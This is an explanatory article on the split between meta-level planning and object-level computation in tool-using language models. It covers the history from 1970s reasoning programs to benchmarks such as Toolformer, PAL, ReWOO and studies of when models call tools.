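# Meta-level reasoning and object-level computation in language-model tool use

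## The two levels and where the distinction comes from

Solving a multi-step problem involves two kinds of work, meta-level reasoning and object-level computation. Meta-level reasoning is deciding which operations the problem needs, in what order and on what inputs. Object-level computation is carrying out those operations, such as looking up a value, adding numbers or running a program. In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers used the distinction for programs that solved equations and physics problems by explicit rules. Some researchers now apply it to language models.

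A language model on its own can only write text, so developers connect it to tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. Meta-level reasoning then also includes deciding whether to call a tool at all, and either a tool or the model can do the object-level work. The plan is the sequence of steps chosen, whether the model writes it out or leaves it implicit in its calls, and execution is carrying out those steps. The model is the trained network alone, while the system is the network together with its tools and the software that runs them. This distinction is useful because a system with a calculator may add perfectly even if its model adds badly.

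### One question, step by step

In *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2025) built a test on World Bank statistics, with questions such as "Which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017?" Their system keeps the figures in separate files, indexed by country code and year. It gives the model 22 tools: thirteen for elementary arithmetic and comparison, seven for finding data, one for recording a thought and one for submitting the final answer.

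The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and outside software runs the tool. In the tool-calling loop, the model reads its instructions and the question and writes one or more calls. The software runs them and adds the results to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes again. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer. Ferguson and colleagues forbid the model to put one call inside another, so every intermediate result has to come back before the model can use it. A faulty call, such as one with a code that does not exist, returns an error message, and the model can try again.

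For the enrolment question the work divides like this:

| Step | Meta-level: what the model has to decide | Object-level: what the tools then do |
|---|---|---|
| Find a measure | That the database must hold some enrolment statistic, and which keywords might find it | Match the keywords against the names and descriptions of statistics |
| Fix the measure | Which of the statistics found is the one the question means | Return its code |
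| Break up the region | That "Western Europe" has to become a list of countries | Return the country codes for the region |
| Get the figures | Which statistic, year and countries to ask for | Read out one value per country |
| Compare | That "highest" calls for a maximum, not a mean or a sum | Return the largest number |
| Answer | That a number is not yet an answer, and that the number has to lead back to a country | Find the number's place in the list and the country's name |

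None of this is hard for a person, but a model can go wrong at either level. The World Bank calls the measure "School enrolment, secondary (% gross)", a name nobody would use in a question, so the model has to recognise it in a list of search results. The regions follow a United Nations classification that places the United Kingdom in Northern Europe. A model that lists the countries from memory instead of calling the region tool may compare the wrong set, and accurate arithmetic will not correct that. A model may also request the right figures but compare them in its own text, without the maximum tool, and pick the second largest.

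The labels are a matter of judgement in places. In *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues (2025) annotated the steps of a near-identical question, about energy consumption in Eastern Europe in 2019. They marked the need for a list of countries as meta-level and finding ten countries as object-level. The need for each country's figure was again meta-level, while finding the figures and comparing them were object-level. They marked the last step, that the answer is the country with the highest value, as meta-level. Their list has no separate step for the decision to compare, which appears only in the earlier remark that the figures are needed "for a comparison". Another annotator might well have divided the steps differently.

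### What one score hides

The usual grade for such a system is the share of questions it answers correctly. Suppose that a correct answer needs both a right plan and right execution, and that no answer comes out right by luck. Write *p* for the share of questions on which the plan is right, and *e* for the share of those on which the execution is right as well. Then

score = *p* × *e*.

A model that chooses the right steps with probability *p* = 0.9 and carries them out correctly with probability *e* = 0.6 scores 0.54, the same as a model with *p* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.9. The first model fails mostly in execution and the second mostly in planning, so they need different improvements. Flawless execution, say from a dependable calculator and database, would raise the first model's score to 0.9 but the second's only to 0.6. Flawless planning would do the reverse. The 0.54 score alone doesn't show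 which improvement would help more.

Both assumptions can fail. Some questions in the World Bank test have yes-or-no answers, and if a botched attempt at such a question still gives the right answer half the time, the score rises from 0.54 to 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.77. A model can also get the enrolment question right by luck, since the same country may rank first on a slightly wrong statistic. And a model that remembers the answer from its training text doesn't need to plan or look anything up.

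The definition of *e* covers only the questions where the plan was right. If an experimenter instead measures execution separately, on plans supplied from outside, multiplying the planning and execution results gives the true score only if the questions that the model plans well are neither easier nor harder to execute than the others.

### From logic to the control of search

*Representation and use of metaknowledge* (Aiello, Cecchi and Sartini, 1986) recounts that logicians were the first to separate the levels carefully, for foundational reasons. "2 + 2 = 4" is a statement within arithmetic, while "Arithmetic contains no contradiction" belongs to the meta-theory, a different theory whose subject matter is arithmetic itself.

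Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the idea for a more practical purpose. A program that proves theorems or solves equations has many legal moves at each step, and the number of possible sequences soon becomes too large for any computer to search. Knowing which move to try is knowledge about the rules, and a programmer can write it as further rules. Davis and Buchanan (1977), in *Meta-Level Knowledge*, defined the concept and applied it to building and maintaining large knowledge bases. Two years later, Bundy, Byrd and colleagues, in *Solving Mechanics Problems Using Meta-Level Inference*, described Mecho, a program that solved textbook mechanics problems from their English wording.

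One of Mecho's problems has two particles, of masses *b* and *c*, hanging from a light string that passes over a smooth pulley, and asks for the acceleration of the first. Bundy and colleagues divide the work into a strategic task, deciding how to get equations that yield the unknown, and a tactical task, proving the particular facts that the strategy calls for. The unknown *a* is an acceleration, so Mecho consults a list of the formulas that contain accelerations. It selects resolution of forces and applies it to the first particle:

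−*bg* + *T* = *ba*.

This brings in a new unknown, the tension *T* in the string. Mecho adds *T* to the list of things to find and looks for an equation that would fix it. It has already used the first particle, so it resolves forces about the second:

*cg* − *T* = *ca*.

Algebra then gives *a* = *g*(*c* − *b*)/(*c* + *b*). The choice of formula and particle is meta-level because it depends on what a formula contains and which equations Mecho already has, not on any mass or force. Proving that the string pulls on the particle, or that a frictionless pulley leaves the tension equal on both sides, is object-level. The program separated the two levels less cleanly than the theory did. Bundy and colleagues admit that they used the same kind of variable for both levels and mixed the two in some of the rules, and they promise to fix this.

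Algebra shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Bundy (2010), in *The Computer Modelling of Mathematical Reasoning*, a textbook that first came out in 1983, asks how a mathematician goes almost straight to the solution of

log(*x* + 1) + log(*x* − 1) = *c*

when the laws of algebra permit an enormous number of rewritings, nearly all of them useless. Bundy's answer is three methods that mathematicians follow without naming them. Attraction moves the occurrences of the unknown closer together, here by merging the logarithms into log((*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)) = *c*. Collection reduces their number: the left side becomes log(*x*² − 1), with a single *x*. Isolation then strips away whatever surrounds that *x*, one function at a time, to give *x*² − 1 = e^*c*, then *x*² = e^*c* + 1, and finally *x* = ±√(e^*c* + 1). Each rewriting is an object-level step. What picks the method is a fact about the equation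 as a piece of notation, such as how many times *x* occurs in it, and Bundy states such facts in a logical theory of their own, the meta-theory of algebra. (Over the real numbers only the positive root satisfies the original equation. The worked solution does not stop to check.)

*An Overview of Meta-Level Architecture* (Genesereth, 1983) gives the definition closest to present usage. Base-level (object-level) actions are the steps that together achieve the program's purpose, and meta-level actions are those involved in choosing among these steps. When a robot arm stacks blocks, the movements are base-level and all the planning is meta-level. In a database, reading a record is base-level and working out an efficient order of reading is meta-level. Genesereth's program runs in a cycle: use the control rules to find the recommended task, carry it out, record that it has happened, and repeat.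 The tool-calling loop is nearly the same, with a trained network in place of the logical rules. Genesereth also points out that reasoning about what to do can take as much work as doing it, or more, so when the best course is fixed in advance, a programmer does better to compile the program so that it skips the deliberation.

Some of this literature moved further from planning. In 1991, Luigia Aiello, Daniele Nardi and Marco Schaerf wrote about how several agents reason about one another's reasoning. Their example was the puzzle of the three wise men, in which each man has to work out what the others can infer. In Ferguson and colleagues' summary of the scheme, an agent's knowledge of the world is object-level, and meta-level knowledge governs the links between agents.

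In Mecho and in Bundy's algebra work, the object-level steps were formal rules that could be relied on once chosen, so nearly all the difficulty lay in choosing them. Because a language model can make mistakes at either level, the distinction, which began as a way to control search, is now also used to work out where an error came from.

### FRANK

The enrolment question descends from FRANK (Functional Reasoner for Acquiring New Knowledge), a system that researchers at the University of Edinburgh built to answer questions from data on the web. Bundy, Nuamah and Lucas (2018) explain how it works in *Automated Reasoning in the Age of the Internet*. FRANK turns a question into a set of attributes and values with a blank in it. For "What was the population of the UK in 2011?", the subject is the UK, the predicate is population, the time is 2011, and the object is unknown. FRANK first tries to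 look up the missing value in sources such as Wikidata and the World Bank's datasets. If that fails, a decomposition rule splits the query into smaller queries, which FRANK treats in the same way.

Their example, from 2018, is the question of which African country will have the largest population in 2021. No source holds the answer, so a geospatial rule replaces Africa with its countries. No source has a 2021 figure for Algeria either, so a temporal rule replaces that query with queries for Algeria's population in earlier years, between 1901 and 2011, which can be looked up. FRANK fits a function to the figures, extends it to 2021 and passes the estimate up to the query above. Once every country has an estimate, FRANK takes the maximum and returns that country's name. *Explainable Inference in the FRANK Query Answering System* (Nuamah and Bundy, 2020) lists two more kinds of rule. One solves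 a question nested inside another before the outer question, and the other works out which items a comparison involves. The enrolment question would only require splitting the region into countries, looking up each one and taking the maximum.

In FRANK, selecting a rule and selecting the operation that will combine the results are meta-level, while the look-ups, the curve fitting and taking the maximum are object-level. The two levels can fail separately. Nuamah and Bundy report that FRANK named Seychelles as the African country with the lowest population in 2010, and note that the sources it searched had not supplied the territory of Saint Helena, Ascension and Tristan da Cunha as a country. The plan was sound, but the answer depended on which countries were in the list FRANK retrieved.

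Bundy and colleagues tested FRANK on 40 questions and counted 80% of its answers as successes, compared with 55% for Wolfram|Alpha and 25% for Google search, even though they had barred FRANK from looking up most of the answers directly. The criterion was generous, however, because an answer counted if it lay within one standard deviation of the truth, and a screenshot in their paper gives the population of Ghana in 2021 as about 30 million with a standard deviation of about 32 million. The results show that decomposition lets a system answer questions whose answers nobody has stored, but they are weaker evidence of how precise those answers are.

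FRANK was limited by labour, since people had to write its rules by hand and a new type of question could need new ones. Language models might be able to plan without such rules, which is why the Edinburgh group turned to testing whether they can. But their planning is harder to inspect. A reader can open FRANK's program and find the rule that split Africa into countries, whereas in a language model the same network writes the plan and, when it has no calculator, does the sums. In the earlier of their two papers, Ferguson and colleagues do not claim that language models have any formal meta-level or object-level component, only that the models can emulate such processes in the text they generate. Applied to a language model, then, the two levels describe the work a problem requires, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to them.

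### Three meanings of "meta-level"

People who use the term do not all mean the same thing, and three meanings in particular tend to run together.

Logicians use "meta-level reasoning" to mean reasoning about how a theory is represented. "This equation contains *x* twice" is a meta-level statement because it is about an equation. Bundy's textbook starts from this meaning, and Mecho's rules about formulas are meta-level in the same sense.

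A different meaning concerns cost. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in their work on rational metareasoning around 1991, treated thinking as something an agent pays for. A computation is worth running if it improves the eventual decision by more than it costs in time or effort:

net value of a computation = expected gain from the better decision − cost of the computation.

Suppose a correct answer to the enrolment question is worth 1, and fetching all the figures a second time would raise the chance of being right from 0.90 to 0.95. The check is then worth making if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.05 on the same scale. Later work wrote the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice in stages, in which the states are the agent's current beliefs and the moves are computations it could run. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to this kind of research, distinguishes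 a ground level, where an agent acts, from an object level, where it reasons about its actions, and a meta-level, where it reasons about that reasoning. Meta-level control settles what reasoning to do and how much, rather than which actions to take. On this scheme, working out the steps for the enrolment question is object-level, while Ferguson and colleagues call the same activity meta-level. A reader who doesn't notice this difference in terms will think the two literatures contradict each other.

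The remaining meaning comes from psychology and concerns monitoring one's own knowledge: sensing that a name is on the tip of the tongue, or knowing that one has never learned the enrolment rate of Luxembourg. The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens developed an influential version of this idea in their work on memory, in which a meta-level monitors and controls the level below. The idea had reached artificial intelligence by 1979, when *Meta-Knowledge and Cognition* (Barr, 1979) discussed studies of people's ability to reason about what they know alongside the use of explicit meta-knowledge in AI programs of the time.

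In research on tool use, meta-level reasoning mostly means planning, or breaking a problem into steps and choosing an operation for each, rather than any of these meanings in its pure form. This is Genesereth's definition, which Ferguson and colleagues adopt. This usage grew out of the logical tradition and kept the aim of controlling object-level steps, but dropped the formal theory in which Bundy stated the control rules. The other two meanings matter when a model must decide whether to call a tool at all. A call takes time and costs money, so the model has to weigh its value. A call is also pointless if the model already knows the answer, so the model needs some estimate of what it knows. A model could plan well and do either of these poorly, so a high score for choosing the right sequence of tools is little evidence that it can tell whether it needed them.

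### Where the line falls

Whether a step is meta-level or object-level also depends on which component is being considered. If a planner has decided to find an enrolment statistic next, choosing the keywords "secondary", "school" and "enrolment" is part of carrying out that step, so it is object-level for the planner. For the search engine, the same choice is meta-level because the keywords determine which comparisons it will make among its thousands of entries.

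There can be more than two levels. In *Meta-Level Inference*, Bundy and Sterling proved theorems in the meta-theory of algebra to derive new control rules. Those proofs needed their own guidance, which Bundy and Sterling called meta-meta-level inference. *Metareasoning as an Integral Part of Commonsense and Autocognitive Reasoning*, a paper on building a self-aware agent, instead argues that meta-level reasoning need not be on an entirely different level from object-level reasoning. That seems about right as a description of a language model's machinery, because the same network can produce the plan and the arithmetic in the same stream of text, but choosing to take a maximum is still different from finding one.

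Researchers therefore have to specify where they draw the line. For a model with tools, the convenient place is the tool call, with the choice of tool and arguments on the meta-level side and the running of the tool on the object-level side. But this makes the line depend on which tools are available. For example, Ferguson and colleagues supply a tool that computes a mean, so the model makes one decision to average and the tool does the summing and dividing. Without that tool, the model has to apply the definition of a mean, calling for a sum and then a division by the count. Part of the execution then becomes part of the plan, although the question and the model are the same.

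## How tool-using systems divide the work

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) shows a language model getting a word problem wrong despite correct arithmetic. Bakers bake 200 loaves and sell 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store then returns 6 unsold loaves. The number left is 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74. The model wrote a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning before the answer. It added 93 and 39 to get 132, then calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. It subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them, so the mistake is in the plan, and a calculator would not have caught it.

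Designers have divided this kind of work between models and tools in several ways, and each division rules out some mistakes and leaves others.

### Single calls

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert tool calls into its own text. For the bakery problem, it could write Calculator(200 − 93 − 39 + 6). Software then pauses the model, runs the calculator and inserts the result before the model continues. The model chooses which numbers to add and subtract, and the calculator does only the arithmetic.

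Nobody labelled the useful calls for training. GPT-J saw a handful of examples and proposed calls throughout a large collection of web text, and software ran them. Write *L*⁺ for the model's error in predicting the words that follow when it has both the call and the result. Write *L*⁻ for its error without the result, either with no call or with the call alone, whichever is lower. Schick and colleagues kept a call if

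*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that they chose for each tool. They then trained the model further on the text with the surviving calls in place.

In one passage, which began "85 patients (23%) were hospitalised alive", the model proposed dividing 85 by 23. The calculator correctly returned 3.70, but the model had chosen the wrong quantities to divide. The call scored −0.02, too low for the filter to keep. But the filter measures whether a result helps prediction, not whether the call made sense, so a search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92 even though it returned an irrelevant article about a pop song.

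Toolformer solved 40.4% of ASDiv, a set of school word problems. The same model solved 14.8% with tool calls disabled, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger and had no tools, solved 14.0%. Toolformer called the calculator on 97.9% of examples across the three mathematics benchmarks, so arithmetic slips can explain few of its remaining failures. Most must come from the expressions the model sent to the calculator or from how it used the results.

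Toolformer could make only one tool call per input, and its training text contained no chains of calls. One call is enough for a calculation that fits into a single expression, but many questions need more. To say which club a footballer plays for now, a model may need to get today's date from a calendar and then search with that date.

### Programs

In PAL, short for program-aided language models, the model writes a whole program and a Python interpreter runs it once, at the end. For the bakery, a program might be:

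```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

Gao and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a few worked examples. It solved 72.0% of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, when it wrote programs and 65.6% when it reasoned in a chain of thought. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), published the same month, described nearly the same method and reported 71.6% with programs and 63.1% with chain of thought. Adding a calculator to correct the sums raised the chain-of-thought score only to 65.4%, partly because the software that picked out the sums missed many of them. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 97.2% with programs and 92.0% with chain of thought, so these early gaps are now mainly of historical interest.

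Using an interpreter helped more when the arithmetic was harder. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits, which leaves the correct steps unchanged. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% with chain of thought, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% with PAL. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's written reasoning was nearly identical with the small and the large numbers, so the errors in those cases were mostly arithmetic. An interpreter also avoids the errors that build up in long calculations. Chen and colleagues point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of getting 50 in a row right.

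An interpreter runs a wrong loop as reliably as a correct one. If Codex had written `baked - sold - returned`, the interpreter would have returned 62. The interpreter therefore didn't guarantee PAL's success on the bakery problem, because the model had to choose a different formula when it wrote code. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an interpreter "faithfully executes a wrong program".

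Chen and colleagues read 198 failures on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text, to see what errors remained when a program did the arithmetic. Most often (47%), the program had the right logic but took the wrong values from the document. Only the logic was wrong in 33%, and both were wrong in 15%. The researchers judged the remaining 5% to be correct answers.

Variable names also affect accuracy, even though the interpreter ignores their meaning. When Chen and colleagues had the model use names like *a* and *b* instead of descriptive ones, its GSM8K score fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. The descriptive names must have been helping the model decide what to write. The interpreter was still essential, because when Gao and colleagues made Codex work out the result of its own program, it solved only 23.2% of the problems.

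### Planning before any tool runs

In the experiments above, the model chose each next step without seeing the previous result. A tool-calling loop lets it use that result to choose the next step. The best-known early form of this loop is ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes a thought, makes a call, reads the result and then decides what to do next. On the bakery problem, it would call the tool with 93 + 39, get 132, call it with 200 − 132, get 68, and call it with 68 + 6.

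Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, had the model write the full plan first, with labelled blanks for the results:

```
#E1 = Calculator[93 + 39]
#E2 = Calculator[200 - #E1]
#E3 = Calculator[#E2 + 6]
```

A language model called the Planner writes these lines. Workers run the tools and fill the blanks with 132, 68 and 74. In another model call, the Solver reads the plan and results and writes the answer.

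This saves a lot of reading. In ReAct, every new step means sending the model its instructions, the worked examples and all earlier steps again. Suppose that the fixed text is *F* tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and that each of *k* steps adds *s* more. ReAct then reads about

*kF* + *s* · *k*(*k* − 1)/2

tokens, while ReWOO reads the fixed text at most twice and each step once, or 2*F* + *ks*. With *F* = 1,000, *s* = 200 and *k* = 5, that is 7,000 tokens against 3,000.

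Xu and colleagues tested ReWOO and ReAct with GPT-3.5. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReWOO scored 42.4% using 1,986 tokens per question, while ReAct scored 40.8% using 9,795. Across six public benchmarks, ReWOO averaged 60.9% and ReAct 58.3%.

Surprisingly, a model does slightly better when it doesn't see its tools' results, as in ReWOO, than when it does, as in ReAct. Xu and colleagues examined 100 failures of each method on HotpotQA and found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. When a tool returned nothing useful, ReAct tended to try a second one, then return to the first, repeating this until it ran out of room. Useless search results contributed to more of ReWOO's failures, 29 compared with 20 of ReAct's. ReWOO's Solver also drew the wrong conclusion from a sound plan and sound evidence in 11 cases, compared with 3 similar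 failures for ReAct. Part of ReWOO's advantage therefore came from GPT-3.5 handling disappointing results badly, and a model that handles them well would gain less from not seeing them.

### Which decisions need earlier results

A plan can leave a blank for a value that isn't known yet, but not for a decision that depends on that value. The wording of the bakery problem fixes every step, so the model can plan them all in advance. Suppose the question left out the 200 and the model had to find it in the bakery's records. The plan could be "look up the number baked, then subtract". If the records counted trays, the plan would lack a step for converting trays to loaves. Xu and colleagues saw similar failures, in which the plan was to search Wikipedia for a person and then extract the person's age from the article, but the article didn't give it. A program can do somewhat better because it can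 contain conditions ("if the figure is in trays, multiply"), but only for the cases that the model foresees.

Their clearest example of a task poorly suited to advance planning comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model has to put a vase in a safe, and the room has 26 other places where a vase might be. If there is one vase and each place is equally likely, a model that searches one place at a time and stops when it finds the vase will check 13.5 places on average, while a plan written beforehand has to list all 26.

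Most of these early systems prompted an existing model. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces a later shift to training models on examples of tool use and then, from 2024, to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful calls. In *Beyond ReAct*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025) used both methods to train a dedicated planner from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The planner writes a graph showing which calls need which results, so that independent calls can run at the same time. With GPT-4o carrying out the plans, the system completed 59.8% of the tasks in StableToolBench, a benchmark of simulated web services, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4 in a ReAct loop. The two systems differ in both executor and planning method, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the planner. GPT-4 with a search method that can abandon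 a failing path and try another reached 70.3%, though it needed several times as many steps. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their planner must get the whole plan right on the first attempt.

Other recent designs mix the two approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hybrid that fixes the broad steps in advance and runs a ReAct loop inside each one. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), the model plans up to five actions at once and predicts the outcome of each. Software runs the actions in order and compares each outcome with the prediction. If they differ, for example because the oven meant to receive a cup is closed, the software discards the remaining actions and the model plans again. Some actions, such as looking or examining, only gather information, and their outcomes can't be predicted. The system discards any other kind of action planned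 after one of these, because the model chose it without the new information.

Zhu and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments, with models from Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.5. The table shows average scores out of 100, and the brackets show token use relative to acting one step at a time.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.8 (1.00) | 89.4 (1.00) | 66.9 (1.00) |
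| Several actions, no checks | 83.6 (0.57) | 82.6 (0.41) | 56.6 (0.38) |
| Several actions, with checks | 88.6 (0.65) | 88.9 (0.69) | 67.8 (0.71) |

Committing to actions in advance without checking their results lowered performance by 5 to 10 points. Adding checks recovered nearly all of that loss with about two-thirds of the original number of tokens. In the two text environments, about 67% of the checked actions turned out as expected, which suggests that many decisions, though far from all, can safely be made in advance. However, the checks only detect results that differ from what the model expected. If a model wrongly subtracts the returned loaves, it will expect 62 and get 62, so the check will miss the error.

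Going step by step may have benefits beyond letting a model see results. In *DisasterBench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to write plans for 26 disaster-response tools, such as flood models and image classifiers, and compared each plan with a reference. Ministral-14B, one of the smaller models, matched 50.6% of the plans when it alternated reasoning with choosing tools, and 33.5% when it reasoned first and then wrote the whole plan. Since the benchmark grades only what the model writes, the gain probably came from writing the plan in small pieces. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly better when it wrote the whole plan at once.

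### Who fills in the arguments

Designs differ in which component supplies the arguments for a tool call. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to planner-executor systems, describes several kinds of executor. One is a simple loop that calls predefined functions, so the plan must already contain every argument. Another is a small model that reads a step in plain language and works out the tool and its arguments. A third is a complete ReAct agent that pursues one goal from the plan.

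Yang, Long and Chang (2026), in *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, divide the work between a planner and an executor. The planner names a tool for each step and fills in values it finds in the user's question. The executor may then revise those values based on earlier results.

This makes argument filling the borderline case. If a system puts 39 where 93 belongs, one designer will call it a planning error and another an execution error, depending on which component wrote the number. It seems better to classify the mistake by the work involved, so that choosing a step's inputs counts as meta-level even when an "executor" does it. (Writing the call in the required format is a further task, which can cost accuracy of its own.)

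Many errors in tool use come from the arguments passed to the tools. In the failed plans from *DisasterBench*, the first mistake was most often a wrong tool, but wrong inputs, outputs or references to earlier steps were also common. Together, these two kinds of mistake outnumbered structural faults, such as stopping too early. The benchmark also tests a simple program that looks for the shortest route through the permitted connections between tools. It chose the right tools 51% of the time but got no plan completely right, because filling in the parameters requires understanding the request.

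Tools offer little protection against wrong inputs. Software can reject a country code that doesn't exist or a word where a number should be, but a calculator can't detect that a valid number is the wrong one.

### How much a tool hides

The designer of a tool decides which choices the model never has to make. In the World Bank test, for example, there is a "mean" tool, and Ferguson and colleagues give a model lower precision if it adds and divides instead. If the model in the bakery example had a tool called *stock_left*, which takes the numbers baked, sold and returned, the programmer would decide whether to add or subtract the returned loaves. The model could then no longer make the mistake that led to 62, though it could still put a number in the wrong slot. Its score would probably rise, but that wouldn't show that it had become better at working out formulas.

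Software libraries often hide decisions about how to solve a problem. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* gives an example in which a question about interest rates leads to a cubic equation. The model's program states the equation and calls SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to solve it. Bundy's work on attraction, collection and isolation was about how to choose the next algebraic step, and here that choice is made inside a single library call. A tool's name can also mislead. The "Calculator" in Xu and colleagues' experiments was a language model that wrote programs, so it could misread a request in ways that an ordinary calculator could not.

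At the extreme, the tool is itself an agent that plans. In *HTAA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks whether places on a ride-hailing company's map are real and correctly described, a job that takes ten tools on average. They grouped related tools into "agent tools", each of which chooses the order of its inner calls and returns a short summary, so the main planner handles only one call and one reply. They left simple, predictable tools as they were, because turning those into agents would add delay and make their behaviour less consistent. The planner has fewer decisions to make, but it no longer receives the raw results. Counting only the planner's calls therefore misses most of the planning, and a bad decision inside an agent tool looks like a tool failure at the planner's level.

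A planner's steps have to match what its tools can do. Yang and colleagues point out that a step can be too coarse for any available tool to carry out, or so fine that it spells out details a tool already handles. They train the planner and executor together, and part of the planner's reward depends on whether the executor's calls are correct. On API-Bank, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, their system scored 75.5%, compared with 73.7% for the best other method they tested.

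### A checker that can refuse

Calculators and interpreters run any well-formed request, even a misguided one, but a proof checker can reject an invalid step. Lean, a programming language that many mathematicians use for this purpose, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and from what is already proved. A language model can propose a whole proof or just the next step, and if Lean returns an error, the model can try again.

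To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the model might propose writing the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). Lean would confirm that this step follows, but would reject it if the model had written the sum as 2*mn*. Choosing what to try is meta-level, as it was for the programs of the 1970s, and checking that the step is valid is object-level. How much the model has to choose also depends on the tools, because Lean has commands that search for proofs of routine steps automatically.

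Theorem provers can also plan in advance. To make training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), researchers at DeepSeek had a large general model break a theorem into intermediate claims, written in Lean with their proofs left blank. A smaller model then tried to fill in each blank. These blanks resemble ReWOO's, but Lean can confirm that the claims would imply the theorem before anyone has proved them.

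Lean gives a stronger guarantee than an interpreter does. A poor choice of steps can waste time or leave a proof unfinished, but it can't produce an accepted proof of something false unless Lean has a bug or someone has added a faulty axiom. Lean doesn't check that the formal statement matches the question someone wanted answered. It will accept a proof that 200 − 93 − 39 − 6 = 62, which is true, even though the correct equation for the bakery problem is 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74, which Lean will also accept.

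## Deciding whether to call a tool, and which one

Most language models can add 21 and 59 unaided but would benefit from a calculator for 867 × 671. Toolformer called its calculator on nearly every maths problem, easy or hard. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) summarises a stricter rule proposed by Hongru Wang and colleagues, that a model should call a tool only when it can't answer the question through its own reasoning. A model can break this rule by answering directly without the evidence it needs, or by calling a tool for information it already has.

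### When a model needs a tool

Earlier benchmarks usually gave each question a fixed label, "needs a tool" or "doesn't need a tool". That works for a question about today's weather, which no model can answer from memory, but less well for arithmetic, because a strong model can do sums that a weak one can't.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) define tool necessity relative to a model. They run the model on a question ten times without tools, at a setting that lets its answers vary. They count the tool as necessary for that model unless all ten answers are right. They then offer the tool and record whether the model calls it.

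They tested four small open models on two tasks. One was a set of 4,000 arithmetic problems, from 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers, with a calculator available. The other was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test factual reliability, with a search tool. Each attempt has one of four outcomes. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, they were:

| | Called the calculator | Did not call it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed it | 438 (11.0%) | 140 (3.5%) |
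| Did not need it | 1,526 (38.2%) | 1,896 (47.4%) |

Qwen3-8B failed to call a tool when it needed one in 3.5% of cases and called one unnecessarily in 38.2%, for a total mismatch rate of 41.7%. On arithmetic, the mismatch rate across the four models ranged from 26.5% for Qwen3-4B to 54.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. On TruthfulQA, all four fell between 30.8% and 41.8%.

No single bias explains these figures. Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often, but on TruthfulQA it skipped needed searches more often than it made unnecessary ones. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed one and on 31% of those where it didn't. In seven of the eight combinations of model and task, never calling a tool would have given a lower mismatch rate. The tools can still be useful, because that rate counts an unnecessary call and a missed one as equally bad.

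### Is an unneeded call a mistake?

Counting a question as needing a tool after one failure in ten runs is a strict test. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting it right in all ten runs, so about 40% of such questions would count as needing a tool. Cheng and colleagues chose a strict test because a model that is only usually right may still benefit from help. On arithmetic, the average share of problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% with five runs to 34.7% with fifteen.

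A looser threshold would move questions from "needed" to "not needed", so there would be fewer missed calls and more wasted ones. The strict threshold may therefore inflate the Llama models' rate of missed calls, but it can't explain Qwen3-8B's wasted calls.

An unneeded call may also be a reasonable precaution, since the calculator is free and accurate and a model can't be certain that its own sum is right. If thinking and acting use resources, as in Russell and Wefald's account, a call is worth making when it improves the answer enough to justify the resources it uses.

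Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared how six open models and GPT-5.5 scored on each question without a tool and when they had to use one. In one task, the models described people and things that real users had asked a chatbot about. Web search improved 154 of the 350 descriptions that GPT-OSS-120B had done poorly or only fairly well without it, but made 48 of the 150 good ones worse. In simple multiplication, the calculator did little harm. Calling a calculator just in case therefore carries little risk, but a search can bring in material that spoils a good answer. Money mattered less, since GPT-5.5's searches cost under $7 for all 500 questions.

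GPT-5.5 averaged 0.85 out of 1 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself whether to search and did so on 32% of the questions. Choosing the better result for each question would have given 0.94, with searches on 39%. That score somewhat overstates what better decisions could achieve, because the better result was picked after seeing both, and some of the differences between them are due to chance.

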